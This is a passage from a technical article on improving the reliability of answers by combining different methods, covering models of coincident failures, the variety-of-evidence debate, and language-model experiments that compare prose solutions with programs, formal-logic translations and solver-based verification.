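The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all draw from one population of programs, so what is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team has to use method A and the other method B, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For a given problem, both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over all problems is:

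joint failure = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same problems are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if problems that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose two types of problem are equally common. Method A fails on 30% of the first type and 10% of the second, while method B fails on 10% of the first and 30% of the second.

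| Problem type | A fails | B fails | A fails twice | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Second | 10% | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 5% | 3% |

If errors were independent, the joint failure rate would be 20% × 20% = 4%. The rate is higher than that when A is used twice and lower when A is used with B, although both methods are equally accurate overall. This is the main argument for adding a different method instead of making more attempts with the first.

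The advantage grows with more attempts. If four attempts all use A, all four fail on 0.41% of problems. If two use A and two use B, all four fail on 0.09%. Littlewood and Miller proved a more general result. When several methods are otherwise equally good, spreading the attempts over them as evenly as possible minimizes the chance that every attempt fails.

A different method may also lower s, because it leads the solver to make different mistakes. In the example, if s is 0.8 for two attempts with A, an agreed answer is right 94.2% of the time. Using B for the second attempt raises this to 96.3% if s stays at 0.8, and to 99.5% if s falls to 0.1.

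Real methods are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, because some problems mislead almost everyone. Suppose that one problem in ten is worded so badly that each method fails on it 80% of the time, while the other nine behave as in the table. Each method now fails on 26% of problems overall. If their failures were independent, A and B would both fail on 6.8% of problems, but they both fail on 9.1%. So a small share of misleading problems can make the covariance positive. Using A with B is still better than using A twice, which fails both times on 10.9% of problems.

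The general reason is that the square of θA − θB can't be negative, so the joint failure rate of a mixed pair can never exceed the average of the rates for A used twice and B used twice. Two different methods can therefore be worth combining even if their errors are positively correlated.

Choosing which methods to pair is harder. If A fails on 15% of the first type of problem and 5% of the second, and B fails on 20% and 60%, the methods have opposite strengths. But B is so weak that they fail together on 3% of problems, whereas two runs of A both fail on only 1.25%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two inferior methods can also make a better pair than the two best ones. For example, method C might fail on half of the first type and none of the second, and D the other way round. Each fails on 25% of problems, which is worse than the 20% in the table, but they never fail together.

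Majority voting among three methods can also fail more often than any one of them alone. Suppose there are three rare types of problem, each making up 5% of the total. A fails on the first and second, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each method alone fails on 10% of problems. But each rare type makes two methods fail, so if their wrong answers match, the vote fails on 15%. Requiring all three to agree would avoid these errors but leave those problems unanswered.

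A description of two methods isn't enough to determine the covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation of difficulties from two experiments. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negative in an experiment where researchers had deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case rather contrived. They concluded that developers have to measure how strongly failures depend on each other, because developers can't assume that failures are independent or better than independent.

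### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science have debated a broader version of this question. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that scientists should put most trust in results they can reach by several independent routes. He called such results robust, and warned that routes can look independent without being so. The variety-of-evidence thesis is a related claim, stated in terms of probability, that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

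Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that a second positive report can support a hypothesis more when it comes from the same instrument as the first than when it comes from a separate one. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability r, or produces random reports that are positive with probability α, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The same instrument gives more support whenever (1 − α)(1 − r) is greater than 1/2.

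Suppose that r and α are both 0.2, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the instrument reports on it directly. One positive report raises the probability to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from a separate instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. An instrument that gave random, mostly negative reports would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable.

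Similarly, in the two-method formula, error correlation makes agreement more trustworthy if a and b add up to less than 1 and s stays the same. For two methods that are each right 30% of the time, with s = 0.1, an agreed answer is right 65% of the time if their errors are independent and 77% if the correlation is 0.5. This happens because two poor methods with independent errors are seldom both right, and correlation makes them right on the same problems more often.

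Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science are rarely random. Running the same statistical command twice on the same data gives the same number, however unsuitable the data are. Claveau therefore replaced random reports with a fixed bias, so an unreliable source either always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one. This changes the numbers in the example.

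| How an unreliable instrument behaves | After one positive report | After a second from the same instrument | After a second from a separate instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports at random | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| It always reports the same thing | 69% | 69% | 84% |

When the bias is fixed, a fully independent source always gives more support than the same source used again, so the counterexample depends on assuming that repetition can expose an unreliable source. Both assumptions are partly true of language models. A model that is guessing will often contradict itself when asked again, but one with a misconception may repeat the same wrong answer every time.

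Claveau then allowed sources to be partly independent, which is more realistic, and the thesis failed again. A small increase in independence sometimes reduced the support for the hypothesis, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable, and few people would rely on such a source.

Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found failures with much better sources by considering a second kind of variety. Two reports can differ not only in their source but also in which consequence of the hypothesis they concern. One set of their numbers would fit a disease that produces each of two markers in 33% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. The patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 33% chance of always reporting positive.

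A positive result for the first marker raises the probability of disease to 79%. Repeating that test in the same laboratory leaves it at 79%. A positive result for the second marker from the same laboratory lowers it to 67%. Even among patients, only about 11% have both markers, so two positive results suggest that the laboratory is biased towards positive results. The probability of that bias rises from an initial 8% to 67%.

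This counterexample works only when the sources report on different consequences. Two methods that solve the same problem report on the same thing. Claveau and Grenier found that the earlier limit still holds in that case, so more independence can reduce support only if the sources have less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Their strongest objection to the thesis is therefore a weak objection to comparing two answers to one question.

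Both of Claveau's models, like Bovens and Hartmann's, assume that a report from an unreliable source contains no information about the truth. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) instead models reliable instruments that make random errors and biased ones that don't always err in the same direction. These assumptions seem closer to how most real solvers behave, since even a weak solver may do better than chance.

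Claveau and Grenier concluded that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. In their least favourable comparison, a small increase in variety didn't strengthen support in about 28% of the combinations of numbers they tried. That figure isn't the chance of meeting an exception in practice, because some combinations are much more common than others.

Partial checks such as casting out nines do test different consequences of an answer being right, but a correct product always passes them, so they avoid the problem with the disease markers. Repeating the test with nines can only catch slips in the test itself. A similar test with elevens lets through about one wrong result in eleven, but mostly different ones from those the test with nines lets through. It would catch 2,946, the miscopied product of 48 and 52 that casting out nines misses.

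## Solving a problem once in words and once as a program

The simplest way to have a language model solve a problem by two methods is to ask it for one solution in prose and another as a program. Most models can write both, and a short program runs in a fraction of a second. How strongly matching answers suggest that the answer is correct depends on what changes when the model writes code instead of prose.

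### What a program changes

Saparkhan and colleagues think the errors in their bus-timetable example are typical. They expect solutions in prose to be prone to miscalculation, while a program may encode the wrong relation between the quantities.

When a model solves a problem by writing a program instead of reasoning in prose, the notation changes and a computer does the calculating instead of the model. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two changes by adding a condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked out the output itself. On 40 algorithmic tasks, running the programs on a computer scored 31.6 percentage points higher than reasoning in prose. When the model simulated the programs, the advantage was only 0.15 points. So at least on these tasks, programs did better because a computer ran them,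 not because the model reasoned better in code.

Prose and programs can get the same average score but fail on different problems, so the notation could still matter for cross-checking. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) reports some evidence of this from visual puzzles, in which the solver looks for a rule that separates two groups of pictures. Prose did better on puzzles that needed high-level concepts and programs did better on those that needed exact calculation, and each often did well where the other did poorly.

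Lu, Geng and Luo (2026) note in *ACED* that programs may consistently calculate the wrong quantity or use the wrong unit or denominator. They examined six problems where programs had overturned a correct prose answer and found that the programs had calculated the wrong thing.

MathPrompter, an early system that Imani, Du and Shrivastava published in 2023, replaced the numbers in a question with letters and had a model write both an algebraic expression and a Python function for the answer. It then compared their results on several sets of random numbers. Two different formulas would rarely match on every set by luck. But a computer evaluates both solutions, so the comparison mainly tests whether the model sets up the same formula twice.

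### Deciding when to stop

Saparkhan and colleagues used agreement between prose and programs to save computing power. Self-consistency often takes 40 samples per question, many of which are wasted on easy questions. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes one prose solution and one program, both at temperature 0, so that it gives its most probable answer in each form.
2. For each different answer, the procedure counts how many solutions in the other form have reached it.
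3. It uses these counts to update the probability that the answer is "safe".
4. If the probability for any answer reaches 97.5%, sampling stops and the system returns that answer. Otherwise the model keeps writing prose solutions and programs in turn, now at temperature 0.7 for more variety, up to a total of 40.

An answer is safe if it is correct, or if taking all 40 samples would also have led to a wrong answer. The second case counts as safe because the procedure only decides whether to continue, and stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy if the full vote would be wrong anyway.

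The calculation needs three probabilities, which Saparkhan and colleagues estimated for each model from 100 training problems per benchmark. The probability that an answer is safe is c, the probability that a solution in the other form matches it is a₁, and the probability that it is safe given such a match is a₂. These give the probability of a match when the answer is safe (q₁) and when it isn't (q₀):

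q₁ = a₁a₂ / c

q₀ = a₁(1 − a₂) / (1 − c)

If the model has written t solutions in the other form and k of them match the answer, Bayes' rule gives:

P(safe) = c q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ / [c q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ + (1 − c) q₀ᵏ(1 − q₀)ᵗ⁻ᵏ]

For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the averages were c = 0.840, a₁ = 0.527 and a₂ = 0.996. A safe answer therefore gets a match about 62.5% of the time (q₁), and an unsafe one about 1.3% of the time (q₀). Each match multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by about 47, and each mismatch by about 0.38. The table applies these factors to an answer from the first program.

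| Prose solutions so far | Number that match the program | Probability that the program's answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.98% |

The model would stop after a match on the first or second try. One match in three tries is just below the threshold, so the model would continue.

The formula assumes that matches are independent once we know whether the answer is safe. This is probably too optimistic, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave about separately written programs. If a question is easy to misread in a particular way, one wrong match makes another more likely, so the 99.98% in the last row is almost certainly too high. The assumption matters little in practice, because sampling usually ends after a single match.

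The measured values of a₂ ranged from 0.991 to 0.999 across the five main models. Saparkhan and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule, which sets a₂ to exactly 1 and stops at the first match between any prose solution and any program. A stricter rule compares only the first prose solution with the first program.

All these rules have a fallback for problems on which one form keeps failing. A method called adaptive consistency also stops sampling when one answer has a large enough lead in the combined vote. For example, if the first four answers are identical, the method calculates a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% chance that this answer would keep its majority no matter how many more samples the model produced.

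### Safe answers and correct answers

A 99.6% chance that an answer is safe doesn't mean a 99.6% chance that it is correct. For GPT-3.5, 84% of answers to the training problems counted as safe, but on the test problems its first prose solution was correct only 68.4% of the time and its first program 66.1%.

When the first prose solution and the first program gave the same answer, that answer was correct at least 88% of the time. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the prose solution was right on 81.4% of problems, the program was right on 78.5%, and their answers matched on 78.6%. Whatever the correlation between their errors, the share of problems both got right must exceed the share both got wrong by 81.4 + 78.5 − 100 = 59.9 percentage points. Even if every pair of wrong answers matched, both would have to be right on about 69.3% of problems for the answers to match on 78.6%, and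 69.3 is 88% of 78.6. The true figure could be much closer to 100%.

The same averages cast doubt on Saparkhan and colleagues' statement that errors in the two forms have very low correlation. If the errors were independent, both solutions would be right on 64% of problems and both wrong on 4%, so they could match on at most 68%. Allowing for differences in difficulty between benchmarks raises this limit only to about 71%. The solutions matched on 78.6%, so the error correlation across all problems must be at least 0.33. As the previous section showed, a second method can still be worth using at this level of correlation.

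### What mixing added and what stopping early saved

The main experiment used 500 problems from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, TabMWP has questions about tables, and FinQA has questions about companies' financial reports. The five main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

Voting was right 84.6% of the time on average with 40 prose solutions per problem, and 85.7% of the time with 20 prose solutions and 20 programs. The gain was largest on MATH, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.3%, even though voting among programs alone scored only 68.2%. The mixture did better than prose alone on every benchmark when averaged across models, and for every model when averaged across benchmarks, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The mixture was not the best choice for every pairing of model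 and benchmark. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on TabMWP with prose alone, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.4% on FinQA with programs alone but only 71.2% with the mixture.

The 85.7% comes from the best of three ways of counting the votes, the one that picks the answer with the most votes within a single form. A simple majority over all 40 solutions scored 85.6%, and giving priority to answers that appeared in both forms scored 85.5%. So with 40 solutions, explicitly checking for agreement between the forms didn't help. With 20 solutions in each form, even a fairly unlikely wrong answer can turn up in both.

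Agreement mattered much more for deciding when to stop. The table shows the effects of mixing the two forms and of the stopping rule separately.

| Solutions | When sampling stops | Accuracy | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | After 40 solutions | 84.6% | 40 |
| Prose only | At a clear majority | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Prose and programs | After 40 solutions | 85.7% | 40 |
| Prose and programs | At a clear majority | 85.3% | 8.2 |
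| Prose and programs | At a clear majority or any match between forms | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Prose and programs | At a clear majority or a match between the first two solutions | 85.6% | 6.3 |

Adding programs improved accuracy by a little over half a point when sampling stopped only at a clear majority, but it required slightly more solutions. Stopping as soon as any answer reached in words matched one from a program then nearly halved the number of solutions and left accuracy about the same. The gain in accuracy therefore came from mixing the two forms, not from the stopping rule.

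Saparkhan and colleagues emphasize that their fastest rule reduces the number of samples from 40 to 4.3, a factor of 9.3. The existing majority rule, using only prose, already reduces it to 7.2, so their method contributes a further factor of about 1.7. Their rule settled 78.6% of problems after two solutions, and more than 90% for some combinations of model and benchmark. MATH problems needed 8.1 solutions on average.

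Saparkhan and colleagues also tested whether agreement between a prose solution and a program is better evidence than agreement between two solutions of the same form. They tried stopping when the first two prose solutions agreed, and separately when the first two programs agreed. Both rules used more samples and were clearly less accurate than stopping when a prose solution and a program agreed. They were also less accurate than a full vote in the same form. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that a second method adds something that repetition doesn't.

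A match between the prose answer and the program's answer was less reliable with a much weaker model. On MATH, Llama 3.2 3B solved 35.6% of problems in prose and 19.2% with programs, yet mixing the two still raised the vote's accuracy from 46.6% to 48.4%. After extra training to improve the model's programs, stopping at the first match scored 49.8%, compared with 51.4% for a full vote on prose alone.

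Sampling can use fewer tokens without a second method. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off a prose solution partway and had the model finish it again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones, so they gave more weight to votes for answers that reappeared. In tests on five reasoning models, this weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off. The fastest prose-and-program rule used 9.8 times fewer tokens than a full prose vote, but the two figures come from different models and baselines, so they don't show which approach saves more tokens.

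### When both solutions misread the question

Saparkhan and colleagues describe eight problems on which the first prose solution and the first program agreed on a wrong answer. In each case the calculation was consistent, but both solutions relied on the same mistaken idea about the problem.

Several of these mistakes involved misreading what a phrase refers to. In one problem, a hunter kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day he kills three fewer cougars, and three times as many wolves as cougars. That makes 12 cougars and 36 wolves on the second day, and 73 animals over both days. Both of GPT-3.5's solutions multiplied the first night's 15 cougars by three and reached 82.

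Another problem describes a school with three classes of 20 students, where half the students are girls. The first two classes contain 27 girls, and the question asks how many boys are in the third. Both of GPT-3.5's solutions subtracted 27 from 30 and answered 3, which is the number of girls in the third class, instead of 17. Putting the answer back into the problem would have revealed the mistake, because a class with three girls and three boys has only six students. This kind of check can catch some errors that a second solution repeats.

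The error can also lie in a mathematical rule. GPT-4o had to find the remainder when a 30-digit number made of thirteen 7s and seventeen 3s is divided by 36. Its solution in words and its program both split the task into division by 9 and division by 4, and used the sum of the digits for each. This works for 9 but not for 4, where only the last two digits matter. Both solutions gave 34 instead of 25, even though the program added the digits correctly.

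A program may not even contain a separate calculation. When Qwen3-Coder had to read an arrival time from a bus timetable, its prose solution took the time from the wrong column. Its program consisted of comments with the same misreading and a line that set the answer to 12:15 p.m. Running the program could only return what the model had already written, so it did not check the answer by a second method. In early tests on questions about text, Saparkhan and colleagues noticed that models similarly tended to put prose reasoning in the program's comments. Mixing prose and programs still improved accuracy in those tests.

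Some of the official answers are debatable. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. Both of GPT-4o's solutions gave 12, the year he breaks even. The official answer is 13, the first year with a profit, but many careful readers would probably say 12.

In seven of the eight cases, the full vote also gave the wrong answer, so the early answers were safe in Saparkhan and colleagues' sense. The exception concerns a worker on $600 a month whose salary rises every year by 10% of the initial amount. After three more years, she should earn $780 a month, or $9,360 a year. The first two solutions both applied the rise only once and agreed on $7,920, but the full vote found the right answer. (Saparkhan and colleagues' own explanation reaches $9,360 by compounding the rises, which would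 actually give about $9,583.)

They conclude that sampling mostly corrects random slips and calculation errors, and does little about misinterpretation. The examples support this, but they were chosen to illustrate failures, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of shared errors come from misinterpretation.

### Changing the question

Another approach is to change how the model receives the problem. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) varied the order of the worked examples before the question, the wording of the question, and its language, then took a vote over the answers. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

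The consistency score is the share of a model's solutions that gave its most common answer, averaged over all the problems. Reordering the examples had the least effect, and every model scored above 0.9. Rewording changed the answers more often, and changing the language changed them most often.

The most varied answers didn't produce the most accurate vote. On 250 school problems that people had translated into ten languages, rewording generally helped most and translation least, probably because the models were much worse in some languages than in English. Combining all three kinds of variation gave the highest accuracy for seven of the 12 models.

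The effect of rewording is harder to judge. On GSM8K, Lai and colleagues took a vote over five answers from a model, one to the original question and four that used the model's own rewordings in different ways. This raised accuracy from 79.7% to 83.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.6% to 95.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. But they compared the vote with a single answer, so some of the gain may come from voting over five. In their comparison using equal numbers of solutions, variation in language did better than self-consistency for the Qwen2.5 models with 16 or more solutions, and generally worse for the Llama 3.1 models.

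Even so, translating the question can expose a misreading that a prose solution and a program might share. In one problem, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days, for 16 weeks. That makes 17 hours a week and 272 in total. In English, Qwen2.5 72B counted 10 hours a week and answered 160. It got 272 in nine of the other ten languages, and 112 in Bengali.

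A person had to understand each problem to translate it, so the translations included outside help. A model that rewords a question by itself may copy its own misreading into the new version or lose information. When Llama 3.1 8B received only its own rewording, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 73.9%.

Lai and colleagues also found that models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.87 for reordering and 0.93 for rewording, but for language it was only 0.49 and not statistically significant. They suggest using the reordering and rewording scores to estimate a model's uncertainty when no correct answers are available. But these correlations compare whole models, so they don't show how far to trust a consistent answer to a particular question.

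### Whether stronger models still benefit

The benefit of mixing prose and programs may shrink as models improve. On MATH, the mixture added 3.4 percentage points over voting on prose alone for Mistral Large, 1.8 for GPT-4o, 0.2 for Qwen3-Coder and none for DeepSeek-R1. The models are listed from weakest to strongest on prose alone. A likely reason is that the stronger models make fewer calculation errors, so a program has less to correct. But DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.6 points on FinQA.

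The saving from early stopping may last longer, since stronger models settled more problems after only two solutions. But a match between the two solutions wasn't more reliable for stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest a₂ of the five models, at 0.991, compared with 0.999 for GPT-4o. Each estimate came from about 500 problems, so only a few cases separate these two models.

Lu and colleagues published a more recent test in October 2026, but they used Qwen2.5 models from 2024. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 prose solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8%. Adding 16 programs from a related coding model and a rule for choosing between conflicting answers raised this to 88.6%. Most of the improvement probably came from the coding model, because a vote among its programs alone, written with the same prompt, scored 86.7%.

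Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026, and these benchmarks would now be a poor way to test them. DeepSeek-R1 already scored 97.6% on GSM8K with the mixture, leaving only 12 wrong answers among 500 problems. Measuring how often prose and programs still both fail on the same problem would require enough harder problems to produce a useful number of shared errors.

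## Translating a problem into formal logic and comparing the results

A model can translate a problem into formal logic and leave the deduction to a symbolic solver, much as it can write a program and leave the calculation to a computer. A person or another program can then compare the solver's result with the answer the model reaches in prose.

### How the risk moves into the translation

Suppose a puzzle states that every guard has a key, that some people with keys can open the safe, and that Anna is a guard. Can Anna open the safe? In the usual notation, ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "there is at least one x", so a correct translation is:

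1. ∀x (Guard(x) → HasKey(x))
2. ∃x (HasKey(x) ∧ OpensSafe(x))
3. Guard(anna)

The question is whether OpensSafe(anna) follows. A solver typically tests this by adding the opposite, that Anna can't open the safe, and looking for a contradiction. The first and third statements show that Anna has a key. But the second requires only that at least one key holder can open the safe, and that could be someone else. There is no contradiction if Anna can't open the safe, and none if she can, so the correct answer is "uncertain".

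Suppose the model gets the quantifier wrong in the second statement and writes ∀x (HasKey(x) → OpensSafe(x)), which means everyone with a key can open the safe. Anna has a key, so the solver derives that she can open it. The deduction is valid, but the answer is wrong. The opposite mistake, writing "some" where the puzzle has "every", tends to leave the solver with too little information, so it returns "uncertain" for a conclusion that does follow from the puzzle.

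A prose solution might expose a wrong quantifier in the formal translation. Suppose the model translates "some" as "all", so the solver concludes that Anna can open the safe. If the model reasons in prose that she may not be one of the people who can, the two answers conflict. But if it also reads "some" as "all" in the prose solution, both methods will give the same wrong answer.

### Comparing the solver's answer with the prose answer

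Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, showed that this pipeline could work with large language models. Logic-LM used the prose answer only as a substitute when syntax errors in a translation stopped the solver from running, and neither system used it as a check at run time.

*Logic-LM* reports results on five sets of problems, with a solver suited to each type. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter contain computer-generated chains of rules, and FOLIO contains logic problems written by experts. LogicalDeduction asks for the order of several objects, and AR-LSAT comes from the American law school admission test. The table shows the results with GPT-4.

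| Test | Prose only | Solver, with prose as a substitute | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The solver could run only a third of the AR-LSAT translations, but it got 60% of those questions right. The overall scores imply that reasoning in prose got about 36% of the same questions right.

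A translation can run and still misstate the problem. Every PrOntoQA translation ran, yet 17% of the answers were wrong, compared with about 1% when the model reasoned in prose. In another problem, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve. The system can also send the solver's error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected translation. This helps fix syntax errors, but the solver can't detect a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning. On FOLIO, the corrections raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%.

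In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how the solver's errors differ from those in prose. Their system has a model translate each problem ten times. A theorem prover answers "true", "false" or "uncertain" for each translation, and the system returns the most common answer. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on 360 ProofWriter problems, 26 percentage points more than chain-of-thought. Logic-LM had scored 79.7% on problems from the same collection. Both systems deduce by exact rules, so much of the difference between them presumably comes from the translations and from voting over ten of them.

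Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then draw the conclusion without the prover. This improved accuracy little, if at all. Tong and colleagues similarly found that programs helped when a computer ran them but not when the model simulated them.

On FOLIO, GPT-4 was about equally accurate with and without the prover, which makes the two sets of errors easy to compare. Olausson and colleagues removed faulty questions, leaving 182. Chain-of-thought answered 75.3% correctly and LINC, which uses the prover, answered 72.5% correctly. Both methods were right on 108 questions and wrong on 21. Chain-of-thought alone was wrong on 24, and LINC alone was wrong on 29. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.25.

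The published similarity scores imply that the two methods gave the same wrong answer on between 10 and 16 of the 21 questions both got wrong. An agreed answer was therefore right between 87% and 92% of the time, a clear improvement on either method alone, but the methods agreed on only about two thirds of all the questions.

The kinds of error also differed. LINC answered "uncertain" 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain-of-thought, mostly because translation loses information. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The translation didn't include the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so the prover couldn't infer that the man was German.

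Reasoning in prose more often led to conclusions that the premises didn't support. For example, one premise says that international students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work. Mike must apply for permission, so GPT-4 concluded that he has an F1 visa, although students with another visa might have to apply too. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for reasoning in prose. But LINC correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for reasoning in prose.

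On closer reading, Olausson and colleagues judged that 16 of the 21 questions both methods got wrong were ambiguous or contained mistakes. That leaves only five shared errors on sound questions, which is encouraging. But questions that only one method got wrong may have had similar flaws, so the real proportion of shared errors could be higher than five out of 74.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

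A comparison of final answers can miss a bad argument that happens to end in the right place. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, instead translated each step of a chain-of-thought and used a solver to test whether it followed. For each step, their system does the following:

1. The model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the argument has already established.
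3. If not, the solver tests whether the formula follows from what the argument has established.
4. If it doesn't follow, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The solver then tests the step again with that premise added.

An argument passes only if every step follows. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is that he is at most 18. This follows from his year of birth only once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Under a rule in the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies.

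It is easy to misjudge what a formula means, even in a short example written to explain a method. Feng and colleagues say that their system would detect a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15". But their added premise only makes 18 the upper limit, and a person who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would therefore classify the step as unsupported, not contradictory.

They tested the system on arguments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ProofWriter problems, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and American tax law (SARA). The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

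| Test | Right answers overall | Arguments that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing was a good sign of a correct answer on the artificial ProofWriter problems, but it meant very little on the biomedical questions, where answers were almost as accurate when the argument failed. An argument with a correct conclusion can still fail because the model left out a step or because the translation was poor.

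The system passed far more arguments than two simpler systems did. One of these translates the steps directly and doesn't search for premises in the same way. It passed only 4.8% of the tax arguments, though 94.1% of the answers it passed were right. When Feng and colleagues switched off the premise search in their own system, it passed 3.3% of arguments on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. So nearly every pass depended on a premise that the model had supplied to make a step follow. A language model used as a judge rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

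When an argument failed, the researchers gave Claude the solver's findings and asked for a revision. The share of arguments that passed rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2% on the three tests, but overall accuracy hardly changed, and on ProofWriter it fell slightly to 74.1%. The revisions mostly made arguments easier to verify and corrected few answers.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated argument follows from the premises. It can't guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation is faithful. Like any verifier that checks only the working, the system will miss a misreading of the question.

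### Translating the same text several times

Another way to test a translation is to make it more than once. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) did this at Amazon Web Services to check chatbots that answer questions about company policies, as described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results and describes the system as a public service.

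A model first translates a policy into formal rules, which people can correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, using the vocabulary of those rules. A solver then compares the translations. It can search for a situation that makes one formula true and the other false, and if none exists, the two are equivalent. For example, "over 65" and "65 or over" differ for someone who is exactly 65.

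Each claim gets a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. By default, the solver tests whether a claim follows from the policy only if all three translations support it. Otherwise, the system reports the translation as ambiguous.

In one example, a chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. This is wrong because visitors can buy park credits for less than their face value. Without credits, a 40% discount reduces the low-season price from $37.50 to $22.50, and a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but $15 of credits costs only $9, and the total comes to $35.34. The solver found this case and didn't approve the chatbot's answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning in prose, both accepted it.

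LINC also makes several translations, but it takes a vote on the solver's verdicts without comparing the formulas. There are only three possible verdicts, so wrong translations can easily lead to the same one. Matching formulas should therefore be stronger evidence that the translations are right.

An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, for 1,689 decisions. About two thirds of the answers were valid, meaning that they followed from the document. The researchers made the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition, or by using questions that the document doesn't answer. Nobody had corrected the automatic translations of the policies.

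| Method | Wrongly approved | Correctly approved | Soundness | Share of valid answers approved | Share of approved answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three prose judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
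| One prose judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% |

Soundness here means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. A score of 99.4% means that 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. The last column is more useful to someone who has just received an approval, because it shows that about one in eighteen approved answers was invalid.

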